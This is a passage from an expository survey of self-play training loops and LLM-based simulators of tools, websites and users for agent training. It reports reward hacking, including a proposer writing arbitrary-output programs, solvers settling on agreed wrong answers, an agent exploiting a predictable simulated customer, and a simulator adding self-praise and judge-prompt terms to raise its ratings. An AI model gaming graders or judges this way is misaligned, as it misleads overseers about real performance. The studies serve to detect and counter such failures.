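The training cycle is the same as for a room generator. The proposer writes tasks, and a filter rejects those that fail a check. The solver attempts each remaining task several times, a grader compares its answers with a key, and training updates both the proposer and the solver. A task might be a short program whose output the solver must predict.

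*Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a widely copied method in which the tasks are programs and a computer runs each one to find the correct answer. Other systems check answers using a proof checker, retrieved documents, a vote among the solver's own answers, or an answer supplied by the proposer. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, observes that researchers have demonstrated greater improvement where the check is stronger. It ranks formal proof checkers as the strongest check and a model's judgement of itself as the weakest.

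### GenEnv, a trained task writer

In *GenEnv*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) train a 7-billion-parameter language-model agent alongside a second model that they call an environment simulator. This second model writes whole tasks and does not predict what follows an action, so it is a generator rather than a learned simulator. Each task includes instructions, descriptions of the available tools and an evaluation specification, such as a reference answer or a small checking program.

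If the agent solves a share p of a batch, the generator's reward is

R = exp(−β(p − 0.5)²),

where β controls how quickly the reward falls away from a success rate of one half. One filter excludes batches from the generator's training if p is below 0.4 or above 0.6. Another keeps an attempt for the agent's training only if it is well formed and the checker runs without an error. The first filter probably does more than the formula. With β = 10, for example, the reward is 1 at a success rate of 50% and still 0.90 at 40%, so among the batches that remain, the best counts only about 10% more than the worst.

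Training raised the agent's average score on five benchmarks from 33.0 to 53.6. Most of the gain came from two benchmarks. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, the score rose from 14.2 to 54.5, and on a function-calling benchmark it rose from 7.0 to 41.8. On travel planning it rose only from 14.3 to 16.6. The agent was also trained on an ordinary dataset, so these gains don't measure the effect of the adaptive generator alone.

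On the function-calling benchmark, GenEnv scored 0.458 in validation, compared with 0.438 for an agent trained on about 3.3 times as much synthetic data, written in advance by the stronger model Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the same benchmark, GenEnv also scored 12.3% higher than a version whose generator wrote new tasks in every round but was never trained. Both ALFWorld and the function-calling benchmark scored single steps instead of whole episodes, so the results provide little evidence about errors that build up over a long task.

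Guo and colleagues saw no signs of reward hacking, but the design allows it because the generator also writes the evaluation specification. Suppose the agent answers all ten tasks in a batch correctly, but five of the answer keys are wrong. The measured success rate is 50%, so the generator gets the full reward and the agent learns from five wrong keys. Both filters let the batch through, since a wrong key can be well formed. It is harder to notice when the grader marks a wrong answer as correct, which can happen because both models start from the same network and may misread a task in the same way. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) studies this case by planting misreadings of task specifications in a model. When the answer key contains the same misreading, training reinforces it.

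GenEnv's gains were measured on benchmarks that have their own answers, so they are not false successes of this kind. Wrong answer keys in its training tasks may instead have made the gains smaller.

### What a data gate prevents

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng et al., 2026) separated the effect of the filter from the effect of the reward. A single 4-billion-parameter model acted as both the proposer, which wrote a Python function and an input, and the solver, which predicted the printed output. A second task had the same structure but used a tiny language with 15 operators and two integer variables, in which every valid expression evaluates to exactly one integer.

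The data gate for Python admitted a program only if it ran successfully and produced the same output twice. Without the gate, any program the system could parse entered the training data. The solver's reward took one of two forms. Under the executed-code reward, an answer earned 1 if it matched the program's real output and 0 otherwise. Under the agreement reward, the solver gave 16 answers, and each earned a reward equal to the fraction of the 16 that matched it. The proposer's reward was always 1 minus the solver's success rate, measured against either the real output or the output the proposer claimed.

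| Proposer's reference | Solver's reward | Gate | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, integer language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Executed code | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Real output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Own claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Real output | Executed code | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Own claim | Executed code | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Real output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
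| Own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

On Python, every run with the gate learned, while every run without it ended far below the untrained model. The ungated runs also got worse at two tasks they weren't trained on, predicting inputs and writing code.

The agreement reward collapsed because its formula does not include correctness. If ten of the 16 answers are correct and the other six are all different, the average reward is 0.41. If all 16 give the same wrong answer, it is 1. Ambiguous programs make this outcome more likely. When a program prints a set whose order changes from run to run, careful reasoning leads to no single answer, so the solver can get more agreement by repeating a stock reply. Pu and colleagues found that once the solver had settled on such replies, faulty tasks earned more than sound ones. Within about 200 steps, the reward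 exceeded the share of correct answers by nearly 1, which means the reward was close to its maximum while almost every answer was wrong.

The executed-code reward failed for a different reason. The proposer got the most reward for programs whose output the solver could not predict, just as a maze generator rewarded for the agent's failure does best by walling off the door. The proposer wrote programs whose output depended on random hashing, how the computer displays decimals, or side effects, so the grader was comparing the solver's answers with real but arbitrary outputs.

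Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability and that no reward they tested is enough without one. The evidence for the second conclusion is narrow because every run rewarded the proposer for the solver's failures, and none used a reward that peaks at intermediate success. The gate also does not fix the flaw in the agreement reward, since 16 identical wrong answers to a sound program would still receive the full reward. The solver did not settle on such answers in runs of up to 700 steps, presumably because working out the right answer also produces agreement.

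#### The integer language

In the integer language, an expression cannot have an ambiguous result. Without the gate, solvers with the executed-code reward stayed near their starting accuracy, while solvers with the agreement reward still declined. Only the executed-code failure therefore depends on quirks of Python. Pu and colleagues call the gate redundant for solvers with the executed-code reward in this language, but the ungated run with a real-output reference reached only 0.50, against 0.61 with the gate. The test had 150 problems, so chance could explain much of that difference and much of the gated runs' modest gain over 0.53.

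#### A grounded proposer made things worse

On Python without the gate, a solver trained on agreement collapsed in fewer steps when the proposer's reward used the real output than when it used the output the proposer claimed. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They suggest that a proposer grounded in real outputs writes cleaner programs, so the solver's answers converge sooner, but not on the correct outputs.

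This explanation is less certain than the collapse itself. It doesn't fit well with the paper's other claim, that ambiguous programs are the easiest to agree on. In the integer language, the grounded proposer's solver also ended with higher accuracy, 0.38 compared with 0.18.

#### How much leakage is safe

In runs with the agreement reward and an ungrounded proposer, Pu and colleagues then let the gate admit a fixed share of the programs that failed its check (the leakage). At 5% leakage, the gap between reward and correctness in training grew from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on the output-prediction test fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Accuracy was still 0.651 at 20% leakage but fell to 0.004 at 40%. A broader average that included other tasks hid this collapse, staying slightly above its starting level even at 40%. The gap in training was therefore a much earlier warning sign than either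 test.

Loosening the gate later did not help. Training with a strict gate for 150 steps and then allowing 5% leakage gave an accuracy of 0.481 at step 500, compared with 0.686 under the strict gate. The same leakage from the start had barely reduced accuracy, so variation between runs may be large.

Late in training, the strict gate let fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs into the data. The solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, then slowly from old tasks, and then stopped improving.

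### When the solver's vote is the answer key

A mathematics question written in words comes with no program that can be run to get the correct answer, so *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the solver's most common answer as the key. The proposer's reward is the earlier formula, 1 − |2p − 1|, minus a penalty for repetitive questions, where p is now the share of the solver's ten answers that match the most common one. The solver then trains only on questions where three to seven of the ten answers agree.

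After each of three rounds, Huang and colleagues compared the answer keys for 200 questions with answers from GPT-4o, which they treated as correct. Accuracy fell from 79% to 69% to 63%. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a similar fall, from 72% to 61% over three rounds, for a system that asks questions about images. By contrast, *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a model's own labels rose over three rounds when the questions came from an existing collection. The methods differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that the proposer's questions cause much of the decline.

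Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to harder questions. Their evidence is that a fixed solver's accuracy fell from 59% on the first round's questions to 47% on the third's. Broken questions would also lower its accuracy. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) used a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to check questions from five rounds of R-Zero and found that the share of valid questions fell from 76.5% to 39.5%. The rule about three to seven matching answers made the problem worse. It removes questions that the solver answers consistently, which are more likely to have correct answer keys, and keeps questions on which its answers vary, as they do when a question makes no sense.

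The same study tested whether invalid questions harm training. It trained one model on the original questions and another on a copy of the dataset in which GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired the 507 invalid ones. The two models performed about the same at first, but the one trained on the repaired dataset finished with an average of 49.9 across seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.5 for the other.

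R-Zero still improved its solvers for a while. The 4-billion-parameter model rose from 42.6 to 49.1 on mathematics benchmarks over three rounds, then dropped to 46.5 in the fourth. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round. All the models finished above their starting scores, so solvers could still improve by training on answer keys that were wrong a third of the time.

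Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, used a measure of progress other than the success rate. They trained a model on the generated tasks and added up how much better it predicted them after training than when it first saw them. Tasks that are trivial from the start score low, and so do tasks that stay unpredictable. Success rates do not capture this distinction in the coin-flip example. In a coding loop modelled on *Absolute Zero*, the measure fluctuated sharply over the rounds instead of rising. The solver's performance also declined, and the proposer's problems became less varied. Liu and colleagues describe the experiments as diagnostic, and note that the measure is new and can count structure that is useless for the task.

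### Does training the proposer help?

The natural control for joint training keeps one of the two learners fixed. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) did this for agents that answer questions using a search engine. The proposer receives a known answer from a public dataset, searches for related facts and writes a question that leads to that answer. Its reward is the solver's failure rate.

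To stop the proposer from writing impossible questions, the system gives the solver the documents that the proposer found and keeps a question only if the solver can then answer it without searching. This check can still pass a question like "Who is the earliest-born individual?", which is easy to answer from five biographies but impossible to answer by searching the whole encyclopedia. Lu and colleagues therefore mix in four unrelated documents. Removing the check lowered the average score from 60.0 to 49.5 on general questions and from 41.6 to 36.7 on questions that require several facts. A follow-up, *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026), uses an external graph of facts to help keep questions answerable as they become harder.

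The original model averaged 41.5 on seven benchmarks. Training only the proposer gave 41.7, training only the solver gave 44.2, and training both gave 49.5. With a fixed proposer, the solver's reward in training levelled off near 0.9 while its scores on two benchmarks rose and then fell. With joint training, the reward later dipped but the benchmark scores held up. The solver trained with a fixed proposer thus earned a higher training reward but was the weaker agent, having mastered a narrow set of questions.

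Other comparisons show smaller gains. *CompassPlay* (2026) reran the *Absolute Zero* method alongside a version that updates the model only on its answers, not on the tasks it proposes.

| System and test | Proposer not trained | Proposer trained |
|---|---|---|
| *Search Self-play*, seven search benchmarks | 44.2 | 49.5 |
| *R-Zero*, mathematics, 4 billion parameters | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| *R-Zero*, mathematics, 8 billion parameters | 52.1 | 53.7 |
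| *Absolute Zero* rerun, coding | 55.0 | 56.9 |
| *Absolute Zero* rerun, mathematics | 48.0 | 47.7 |

In the rerun, rewarding the proposer for difficulty helped a little on coding and not at all on mathematics. The figures for the untrained proposer come from a single run, and its proposals still changed as the solver learned because one network plays both roles. Gains from joint training can also stop early. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains search agents in a similar loop, reports large improvements in the first round and little or none after the second.

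### Drift without false success

Because a computer can check proofs written in the Lean language, they allow a test of the generator's objective with a reliable grader. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) set a 7-billion-parameter model to prove 3,323 theorems. For each theorem still unproved, the generator, called the proposer, wrote a related and supposedly easier one for practice. The proposer's reward favoured theorems that the solver proved occasionally.

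Over a long run, the proposer drifted toward theorems with long conclusions. More than 80% eventually had the form "A or B or C", compared with less than 10% of the target theorems, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver proved many of these theorems, and every proof was valid, but they did little to help with the targets.

Bailey and colleagues added a Guide, a frozen copy of the model that scores each practice theorem for relevance and clarity. With the Guide, the practice theorems stayed similar in form to the targets, and the projected final share of targets proved rose from 65.5% to 67.1%. This gain is modest, given that the researchers advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. Freezing the proposer gave a lower share than training it without the Guide, even though the unguided proposer drifted, because the solver soon exhausted what a fixed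 proposer could write. The Guide also depended on the researchers, who read generated theorems during a long trial run and adjusted its instructions to penalise the flaws they saw.

*CompassPlay* shows that a more sophisticated objective can drift too. It rewards the proposer more when training on a new task would change the solver in the same direction as training on a reference task. In the Lean experiments, the reference was the proof of a theorem that the proposer could see, and the proposer learned to copy that theorem. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible tasks were near copies, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying.

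In these Lean experiments the objective was at fault, so a better grader would not have helped. With Pu and colleagues' agreement reward, the grader created the false success. R-Zero has both problems, because its proposer searches for questions that split the solver's vote, and that vote also determines the answer key. The two faults need different checks. Comparing generated tasks with target tasks reveals drift, while regrading a sample of answers against an independent source reveals false success. A second language model may not be independent enough. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* cites evidence that wrong answers accepted by one model judge are also accepted by judges from other model families.

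Several recent systems use task checks to decide the proposer's reward as well as which tasks enter the training data. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) explains that rewarding medium difficulty alone often leads to ill-posed or unsolvable tasks, and withholds the reward from tasks that fail a quality check. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) gives no reward for tasks whose completion it cannot verify. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) penalises problems rejected by a filter that checks format, running time and test cases, and rejections fell during training. The problems may have improved, or the proposer may only have learned to satisfy the filter.

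### From written tasks to simulated dynamics

None of these experiments trains a policy on a learned simulator's predictions of what follows an action. Generator drift is the finding that carries over most directly to that setting, because it requires only a reward based on the learner's results. The warning about agreement also carries over, because networks fitted to the same recordings can share a mistake, just as 16 answers from one solver can.

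The data gate's success is harder to repeat with a learned simulator. Running a Python program gives its true output with little computation, but the equivalent check for a simulated room requires driving the real robot. Running the simulator twice and comparing the results would not work, because this test would accept a simulator that always lets the robot pass through the table and reject an accurate simulator of slipping wheels, whose results should vary between runs. The leakage thresholds do not transfer either, because a Python task has one answer, whereas errors in a rollout build up from step to step.

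Bailey and colleagues sketch how their method might extend to robots. A language model would set the goal, a learned world model would supply the environment, and a vision-language model would grade the result. Every part would be a learned network, and none would be as reliable as Lean. They argue that people learn from problems they set themselves despite checking their own work imperfectly, so perfect verification may be unnecessary. R-Zero's early gains give that view some support, but they lasted only a few rounds, and they came on questions where a wrong answer key for one does not corrupt the next.

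## Language models that simulate websites, tools and users

A language model can write the tasks that an agent practises. It can also simulate the result of each action by writing the webpage, tool reply or customer answer that the agent sees next. When it does, it serves the same purpose as the robot's video model, and agents can exploit its errors in the same way.

### How the simulation works

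Suppose an agent works for an airline and a customer wants a later flight. In a real system, the agent sends a command to a booking program, which changes a database and returns a message. In a simulation, a language model writes the message the program would have returned, based on the list of tools, the starting state, the conversation so far and the agent's latest command. Another language model can play the customer, following a hidden description of what the customer wants. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a single model that simulates seven kinds of environment, including command-line terminals, search engines and phone screens converted to text.

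Some simulators write out the whole next state, but simulators of websites often predict only what changes, because webpages can run to thousands of words and a click usually affects only a few elements. In another approach, a language model writes a program once, and that program serves as the simulator. Li and colleagues note that running code enforces rules more reliably than free-form prediction, though a bug in the program would affect every rollout.

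Several kinds of simulator error matter for training. The simulator may output a false result, such as a flight that does not exist. It may lose track of an earlier step and offer a seat that the agent has already booked. It may produce contradictory records, such as a confirmation for a new flight and a booking that still lists the old one. It may also give the agent too much help, as when a simulated customer offers a booking number that a real customer would have to look up. Excessive help is especially likely to create spurious skills because it directly raises the agent's score.

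### Correct messages, wrong records

In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models correctly predict a tool's behaviour. They ran the real code for 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments to obtain the correct message and records for each call. Seven leading models from early 2026 then had to predict both exactly, given the call, the tool's code and the records before the call. The table shows the results for GLM-5, which predicted messages most accurately, and the range across all seven models.

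| Changes to the records | GLM-5: message correct (%) | GLM-5: records correct (%) | All seven: records correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77 | 100 | 99–100 |
| 1 | 96 | 64 | 36–72 |
| 2 | 92 | 24 | 8–28 |
| 3 | 90 | 28 | 24–36 |
| 4 | 86 | 22 | 6–30 |
| 5 | 90 | 2 | 0–4 |
| 6 | 60 | 4 | 0–8 |
| 7–12 | 70 | 28 | 4–28 |

The models got the records right in only 10 to 23% of the calls that changed something. Letting them reason before answering raised this only to 19 to 25%. Accuracy rises again in the last row because many of the largest updates are repetitive, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar.

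Exact matching is a strict test. Between 23 and 28% of the failures on calls with three or more changes were unavoidable because they involved values no model could know, such as the time of execution. Leaving out those failures would raise GPT-5.4's accuracy on such calls only from 19% to about 25%.

The errors are also hard to notice. For four of the seven models, 50–64% of the failures on these calls came with exactly the right message. The agent then can't detect the error until it looks up the record, and a grader that checks the simulated records may wrongly reward or penalise the agent.

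In one example, the agent submitted three valid wildlife observations, and four models rejected them for reasons not found in the tool's code. One rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart, and the other three marked valid latitudes as invalid. In another example, the records listed a task as in progress, but DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that it was already complete. When asked to analyse Toyota's shares, the same model added an invented analysis of Sony's.

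Liu and colleagues supplied the correct records before every call, so their figures don't include errors from forgetting earlier steps. A simulator that has to work out the current state from a long conversation can make those errors too. However, the tools were unfamiliar to the models, which may have made other errors more likely. Li and colleagues cite a study in which models trained on tens of thousands of recorded episodes predicted the next state of simple text games with about 99% accuracy. Even at that rate, if errors were independent, only about 74% of 30-step rollouts would be error-free.

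Training data affected these simulators much as it affected the robot simulators trained on few failures. When Liu and colleagues trained a small model only on calls that changed the records, it never produced the right message for a call that failed or changed nothing. When they trained it on a balanced mixture, it produced the right message for such calls 78% of the time. This version also predicted 45.3% of all the records correctly, compared with 42.3% for the best of the large models. However, its accuracy was only 2% when a call made five changes.

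### An agent that overfitted to a simulated customer

*LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents exploit a simulated user. The agents handle customer-service requests by talking to the customer and changing a database. Only the customer is simulated, while ordinary code runs the database and enforces the company's rules. The grader compares the final database with the correct one.

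Researchers trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer for both, at a temperature of 0.1 for one copy, which made the customer's replies predictable, and 1.0 for the other. The researchers then tested both copies on τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, with either DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-4.1 as the customer.

The agent trained with the predictable customer received higher training rewards and improved faster. But when GPT-4.1 played the customer, this agent's score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. Its scores stayed high when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer. The agent trained with the more varied customer received lower rewards during training, but its scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or kept rising, and it eventually overtook the other agent.

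The decline appeared with one customer and not the other, although the agent, the benchmark and the grader were the same, so the agent had come to depend on how DeepSeek-V3.2 behaves. Higher training reward alone would be weak evidence of this dependence, since a predictable customer is easier to serve. The comparison of temperatures also shows that predictability contributed to the dependence, as it did in Ha and Schmidhuber's shooting game.

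Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent found phrasings that drew out extra hints or favourable replies. The experiment doesn't establish this, because habits that merely suited DeepSeek-V3.2's way of writing could produce the same result. The test also replaced one simulated customer with another, so it doesn't show how either agent would perform with human customers.

The same problem affects how to interpret the paper's main result. Its best agent scored 79.5% on τ²-Bench, up from 40.7% before training, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer in both training and testing. The 80.0% listed for GPT-5 comes from tests with GPT-4.1 as the customer. Training at a temperature of 1.0 should have reduced the agent's dependence on its training customer, but a fair comparison would test both agents with the same unfamiliar customer.

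### Do simulated users make agents look better?

Two 2026 studies compared simulated users with people on τ-bench tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared 31 language models with 451 human participants. Agents succeeded more often with the simulated users, which were more cooperative than people and showed less frustration and ambiguity.

*Lost in Simulation* found a less uniform bias. Tests with simulated users overestimated agents' success on moderately difficult retail tasks but underestimated it on the hardest ones. Changing the language model that played the user shifted success rates by up to 9 percentage points.

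Simulated users can therefore make agents look better than they are, but the bias depends on the task and the model, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct it. Both studies tested agents that had already been trained. Training an agent against one simulated user could widen the gap, as in the experiment by Zeng and colleagues.

### When a simulator is rewarded by a judge

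Simulators can also exploit errors in how they are scored. *Qwen-AgentWorld* trains its simulator partly by reinforcement learning, with another language model as the judge. The judge rates each predicted observation from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. During training, the simulator began adding two kinds of text that did not make the simulation more accurate: praise for its own output, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and terms from the judge's instructions that led to higher ratings.

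The Qwen team used three countermeasures:

- For some of the data, a program checks the prediction and gives a score of 0 or 25, which praise cannot affect.
- The judge's instructions require an exact match wherever the correct output is fully determined, such as the contents of a file, so praise there earns nothing.
- The system extracts the predicted observation before judging, so the judge never sees praise in the simulator's reasoning.

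The reward combines the judge's score and the program's score in a ratio of nine to one. The judge's score runs from 5 to 25. If the reward is a weighted sum, praise that raised all five ratings by one point would add 4.5 points, while failing the program's check would subtract only 2.5. The check therefore reduces the incentive for such praise but does not remove it, so the other two measures are still necessary.

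This failure differs from generator drift because the reward comes from a judge rather than from the agent's results. It could still mislead an agent. For example, if a simulated booking system reports success whatever the agent does, the agent gains nothing by checking its work.

#### Skills that transferred

Agents trained in the finished simulator improved in real software, though the results depended heavily on the simulator's instructions. The table gives success rates on two benchmarks of multi-step tool use.

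| Training | Tool Decathlon (%) | MCPMark (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None in the simulator | 32.4 | 21.5 |
| Simulator without control instructions | 31.5 | 24.6 |
| Simulator with control instructions | 36.1 | 33.8 |

The control instructions specified how the simulator should respond at each turn and what final state the task required. They also introduced difficulties, such as failed calls and incomplete results, so the gains could come from more accurate replies, harder practice or both.

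For web search, the Qwen team used entirely fictional worlds so that the agent could not answer from memory or mistake invented facts for real ones. The team also told the simulator to keep complete answers out of its search summaries. After this training, the agent's accuracy on WideSearch, a benchmark that uses the real web, rose from 34.0 to 50.3. An agent trained with a live search engine reached 45.6 in a comparison covering the first 60 training steps.

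The agent trained in the simulator increased the number of full pages it opened per task from 2.5 to 4.0, while the agent trained on live search reduced it to 1.5. Real search summaries often contain enough information, so opening more pages was partly a response to an artificial restriction in the simulator. The habit still came with better results on the real web, so it was not a spurious skill.

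### Updating the simulator and the agent together

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COMAP*, update the simulator as the agent changes. Both start from the same Qwen model and receive initial training on expert demonstrations and recorded transitions. The system then repeats a cycle:

1. The agent drafts an action, and the simulator predicts the next observation.
2. The agent keeps or revises the draft in light of the prediction, then acts in the benchmark environment.
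3. The simulator trains on the observation that the environment actually returned.
4. The agent trains on expert actions and on its own decisions to keep or revise drafts.

Every update of the simulator therefore uses real observations. To protect the agent's training, the agent also receives the real observation whenever the simulator's prediction differs from that of a more slowly updated copy. The agent looks only one step ahead and gets no reward for a predicted success, so it has little opportunity for model exploitation.

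The agent's own updates are less well grounded because its confidence helps determine which revisions become training targets, so training could reinforce its confident mistakes. Liu and colleagues report that revisions turned 8 to 11% of successful drafts into failures, depending on the benchmark. Their figures for the shopping benchmark are inconsistent, because they report harmful revisions to 9% of successful drafts but unnecessary revisions to only 7%, and every harmful revision is unnecessary by their definitions.

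With an 8-billion-parameter model, CoMAP averaged 72.1% across household, science, shopping and tool-use tasks, compared with 69.5% for the best competing method with a fixed simulator. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the averages were 60.2% and 51.5%. The competing methods differ in other ways too, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of updating the simulator.

In a more direct test, Liu and colleagues froze CoMAP's simulator after its initial training. On household tasks, its accuracy in predicting what an action would change fell by 26.9 points for the smaller model and 29.1 for the larger. This supports the theory that a simulator must be refitted as the agent changes. But they report only prediction accuracy for this test, and the audit of the walking robot found that better predictions do not necessarily produce better policies.

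Most of the improvement in prediction came from real data collected by the current agent. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the larger model's prediction score was 57.3 after ordinary supervised training and 84.0 after training on the agent's own transitions. CoMAP also uses a copy of the simulator that has seen the real outcome to guide the other copy's predictions, which raised the score to 90.3.

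Looking further ahead made the agent worse, even though it carried out only one action before planning again from a real observation. On the science tasks, the smaller model's prediction score fell from 86.1 at one step to 32.4 at ten, and the agent's success rate fell from 51.6% to 24.8%.

An earlier system, *WebEvolver* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), also trains a web agent and its simulator on trajectories from real websites. The simulator then generates more practice trajectories for the agent, so invented pages can enter the agent's training data. The researchers report a gain of about 10% over other self-improving web agents.

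DreamGym, another system from 2025, relies more heavily on simulation. A language model generates both the observations and the rewards, drawing on a store of real trajectories. In some environments, DreamGym's agents matched agents trained by reinforcement learning on real interactions. The system favours tasks on which the agent's results vary, which carries the same risk as the coin flip described earlier. A simulator that responds inconsistently could make results vary even when the agent has nothing to learn from the task.

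Learning to predict can also help when one network is both the simulator and the agent. The Qwen team trained a model only to predict observations, then tested it as an agent without further training. Its success rate on a benchmark of terminal tasks rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. But in the robot experiments, repairing Cosmos Policy's predictions did not improve its control.

### Language drift, an older problem

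Researchers saw joint training go wrong in dialogue systems before the current generation of language models. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained two agents to negotiate over dividing a set of objects. The agents first learned from human conversations, then practised against each other to get better deals. When both agents were updated, their messages diverged from human language, so the researchers kept one agent fixed.

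In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), Lee, Cho and Kiela trained one agent to translate French into English and another to translate that English into German. Training rewarded only the final German. The German improved, but the English drifted away from normal usage because the reward did not depend on whether a person could understand it. Adding training objectives that tied the English to ordinary text and to images reduced the drift.

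The same could happen if a simulated customer and an agent were trained together to make successful bookings, since they might settle on a shorthand that no real customer uses. The systems described above do not train the simulator for task success. Zeng and colleagues kept their simulated customer fixed, and CoMAP trains its simulator to reproduce real observations.

The experiment by Zeng and colleagues demonstrates one of the dangers named in the survey by Zong and colleagues, overfitting to a training partner, although the partner in this experiment did not change. Loss of diversity has appeared in models that write tasks, but none of the experiments described here demonstrates it in a simulator of websites or tools. The experiments also do not establish whether joint training stays stable over a long run, since CoMAP's standard setting is only three rounds.

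## Tests for spurious skills and how well they work

A policy that does well in training and badly in the real environment may have learned a spurious skill, may have practised a genuine skill too narrowly, or may be facing an environment that has changed. Each cause needs a different repair, so diagnosis has to come first.

### Four reasons a skill can fail outside training

Suppose the wheeled robot reaches the door in 95% of simulated attempts but only 40% of real ones.

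| Cause | Example | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator error | The simulated robot drives through the table | The same commands from the same start end at the door in the simulator and at the table in the room |
| Faulty grader | The grader counts a crossing once the door fills the camera image | The same commands end short of the door in both places, and a person marks both attempts as failures |
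| Narrow training coverage | The robot practised only on wood, but part of the room has always had carpet | Real attempts succeed on wood and fail on carpet, and practice on carpet closes the gap |
| Change in the environment | Someone laid a carpet after training | The same policy used to succeed in this room, and succeeds again once someone removes the carpet |

Only a simulator error or a faulty grader makes the skill spurious.

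A real robot never repeats a movement exactly, which makes tests that replay commands hard to interpret. Using a noise model based on measurements of a small wheeled robot, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) found in *Sim2Real Predictivity* that identical command sequences could end in very different places. A tester should therefore first replay a successful real recording on the real robot several times. If a third of those replays fail, one failed replay of simulated commands is only weak evidence that the skill is spurious.

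In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) replayed one drawer-opening sequence on a real robot arm, in a hand-written simulator and in two versions of a video model. The version they refitted on about 100 real attempts per task stayed closest to the real arm. This comparison covers only one sequence, and Reka's *WorldModelGym* notes that researchers rarely test directly whether simulated and real trajectories match under the same actions.

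Automatic scoring of replays is weak. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) compared 128 generated videos with real ones made from the same actions. Three standard measures of image difference correlated only about 0.4 with people's judgments of whether the videos matched. A small error at the gripper can decide whether a grasp succeeds while changing very few pixels.

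### Imagined and real success side by side

The most direct test compares how the policy performs in the simulator and in the real environment during training. At regular intervals, the tester freezes the policy, runs it from matching starting positions in both, and scores all the attempts with the same trustworthy grader. A widening gap between the scores is a warning sign of spurious skills. This comparison revealed such skills in the agents in Ha and Schmidhuber's shooting game, and it also revealed the divergence in WoVR before its refit.

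Real trials are slow, so testers usually run too few to measure success rates precisely. WoVR's robot picked up a banana in 26 of 30 trials, or 87%. Wilson's method, a standard formula, gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70% to 95%. If the success rate in the simulator were 90%, this result would be consistent with a simulator that is almost exactly right or one that overstates success by nearly 20 points. Narrowing the margin to 5 points either way would take about 175 trials, or more than 17 hours at the six minutes per run that Kadian and colleagues needed.

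A policy with a perfect test score may still fail sometimes. Sharma and colleagues trained a policy further on one task, closing a drawer, and its real-world success rate rose from 62% to 100%, with a reported standard error of zero. If they ran their usual 50 trials, that result is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 7%.

Equal success rates can also hide disagreement. If the robot succeeds from eight of ten starting positions in both simulation and reality, but not from the same eight, the simulator may be right about as few as six of the ten. *X2Real* (2026), which describes a hand-built simulator for robot arms, reports on a policy that put a spoon into a bowl in 100% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones, but did so in different ways in the two settings.

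Comparing individual attempts catches more spurious skills. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had people compare simulated attempts with real references and grade each from 0 to 3. The attempts came from 324,000 short video segments, chained together 20 to 30 at a time. A flawed video with the right outcome earned 2 points and a clean video with the wrong outcome earned 1, so visual quality could not make up for a wrong outcome. The most reliable simulators kept following the robot's actions over long rollouts, which mattered more than short-term visual realism.

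Side-by-side trials miss any mistake that both sides share. If the same faulty grader scores both sets of attempts, the two success rates can agree and both be wrong, as when a solver's answers all agreed but were all incorrect. The trials also miss failures too rare to appear in the sample.

### Ranking policies with known real results

A team that has several finished policies, and knows how well each works on the real robot, can check whether the simulator puts them in the right order. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation,

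ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of policies and d is the difference between a policy's simulated and real rank. A value of 1 means identical order and −1 means reversed order. Many studies report Pearson's correlation instead, which measures how closely the success rates follow a straight line. Neither measure detects a wrong scale. A simulator that halved every policy's success rate would score a perfect 1 on both.

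#### Agents that slid along walls

Kadian and colleagues ran an early and influential test of this kind with Habitat, a hand-written simulator. They scanned a 6.5 by 10 metre room with cardboard obstacles in three layouts, then ran nine navigation agents in both the scan and the room. The real runs, 45 per agent, took 40.5 hours in total, while the simulated runs took less than a minute.

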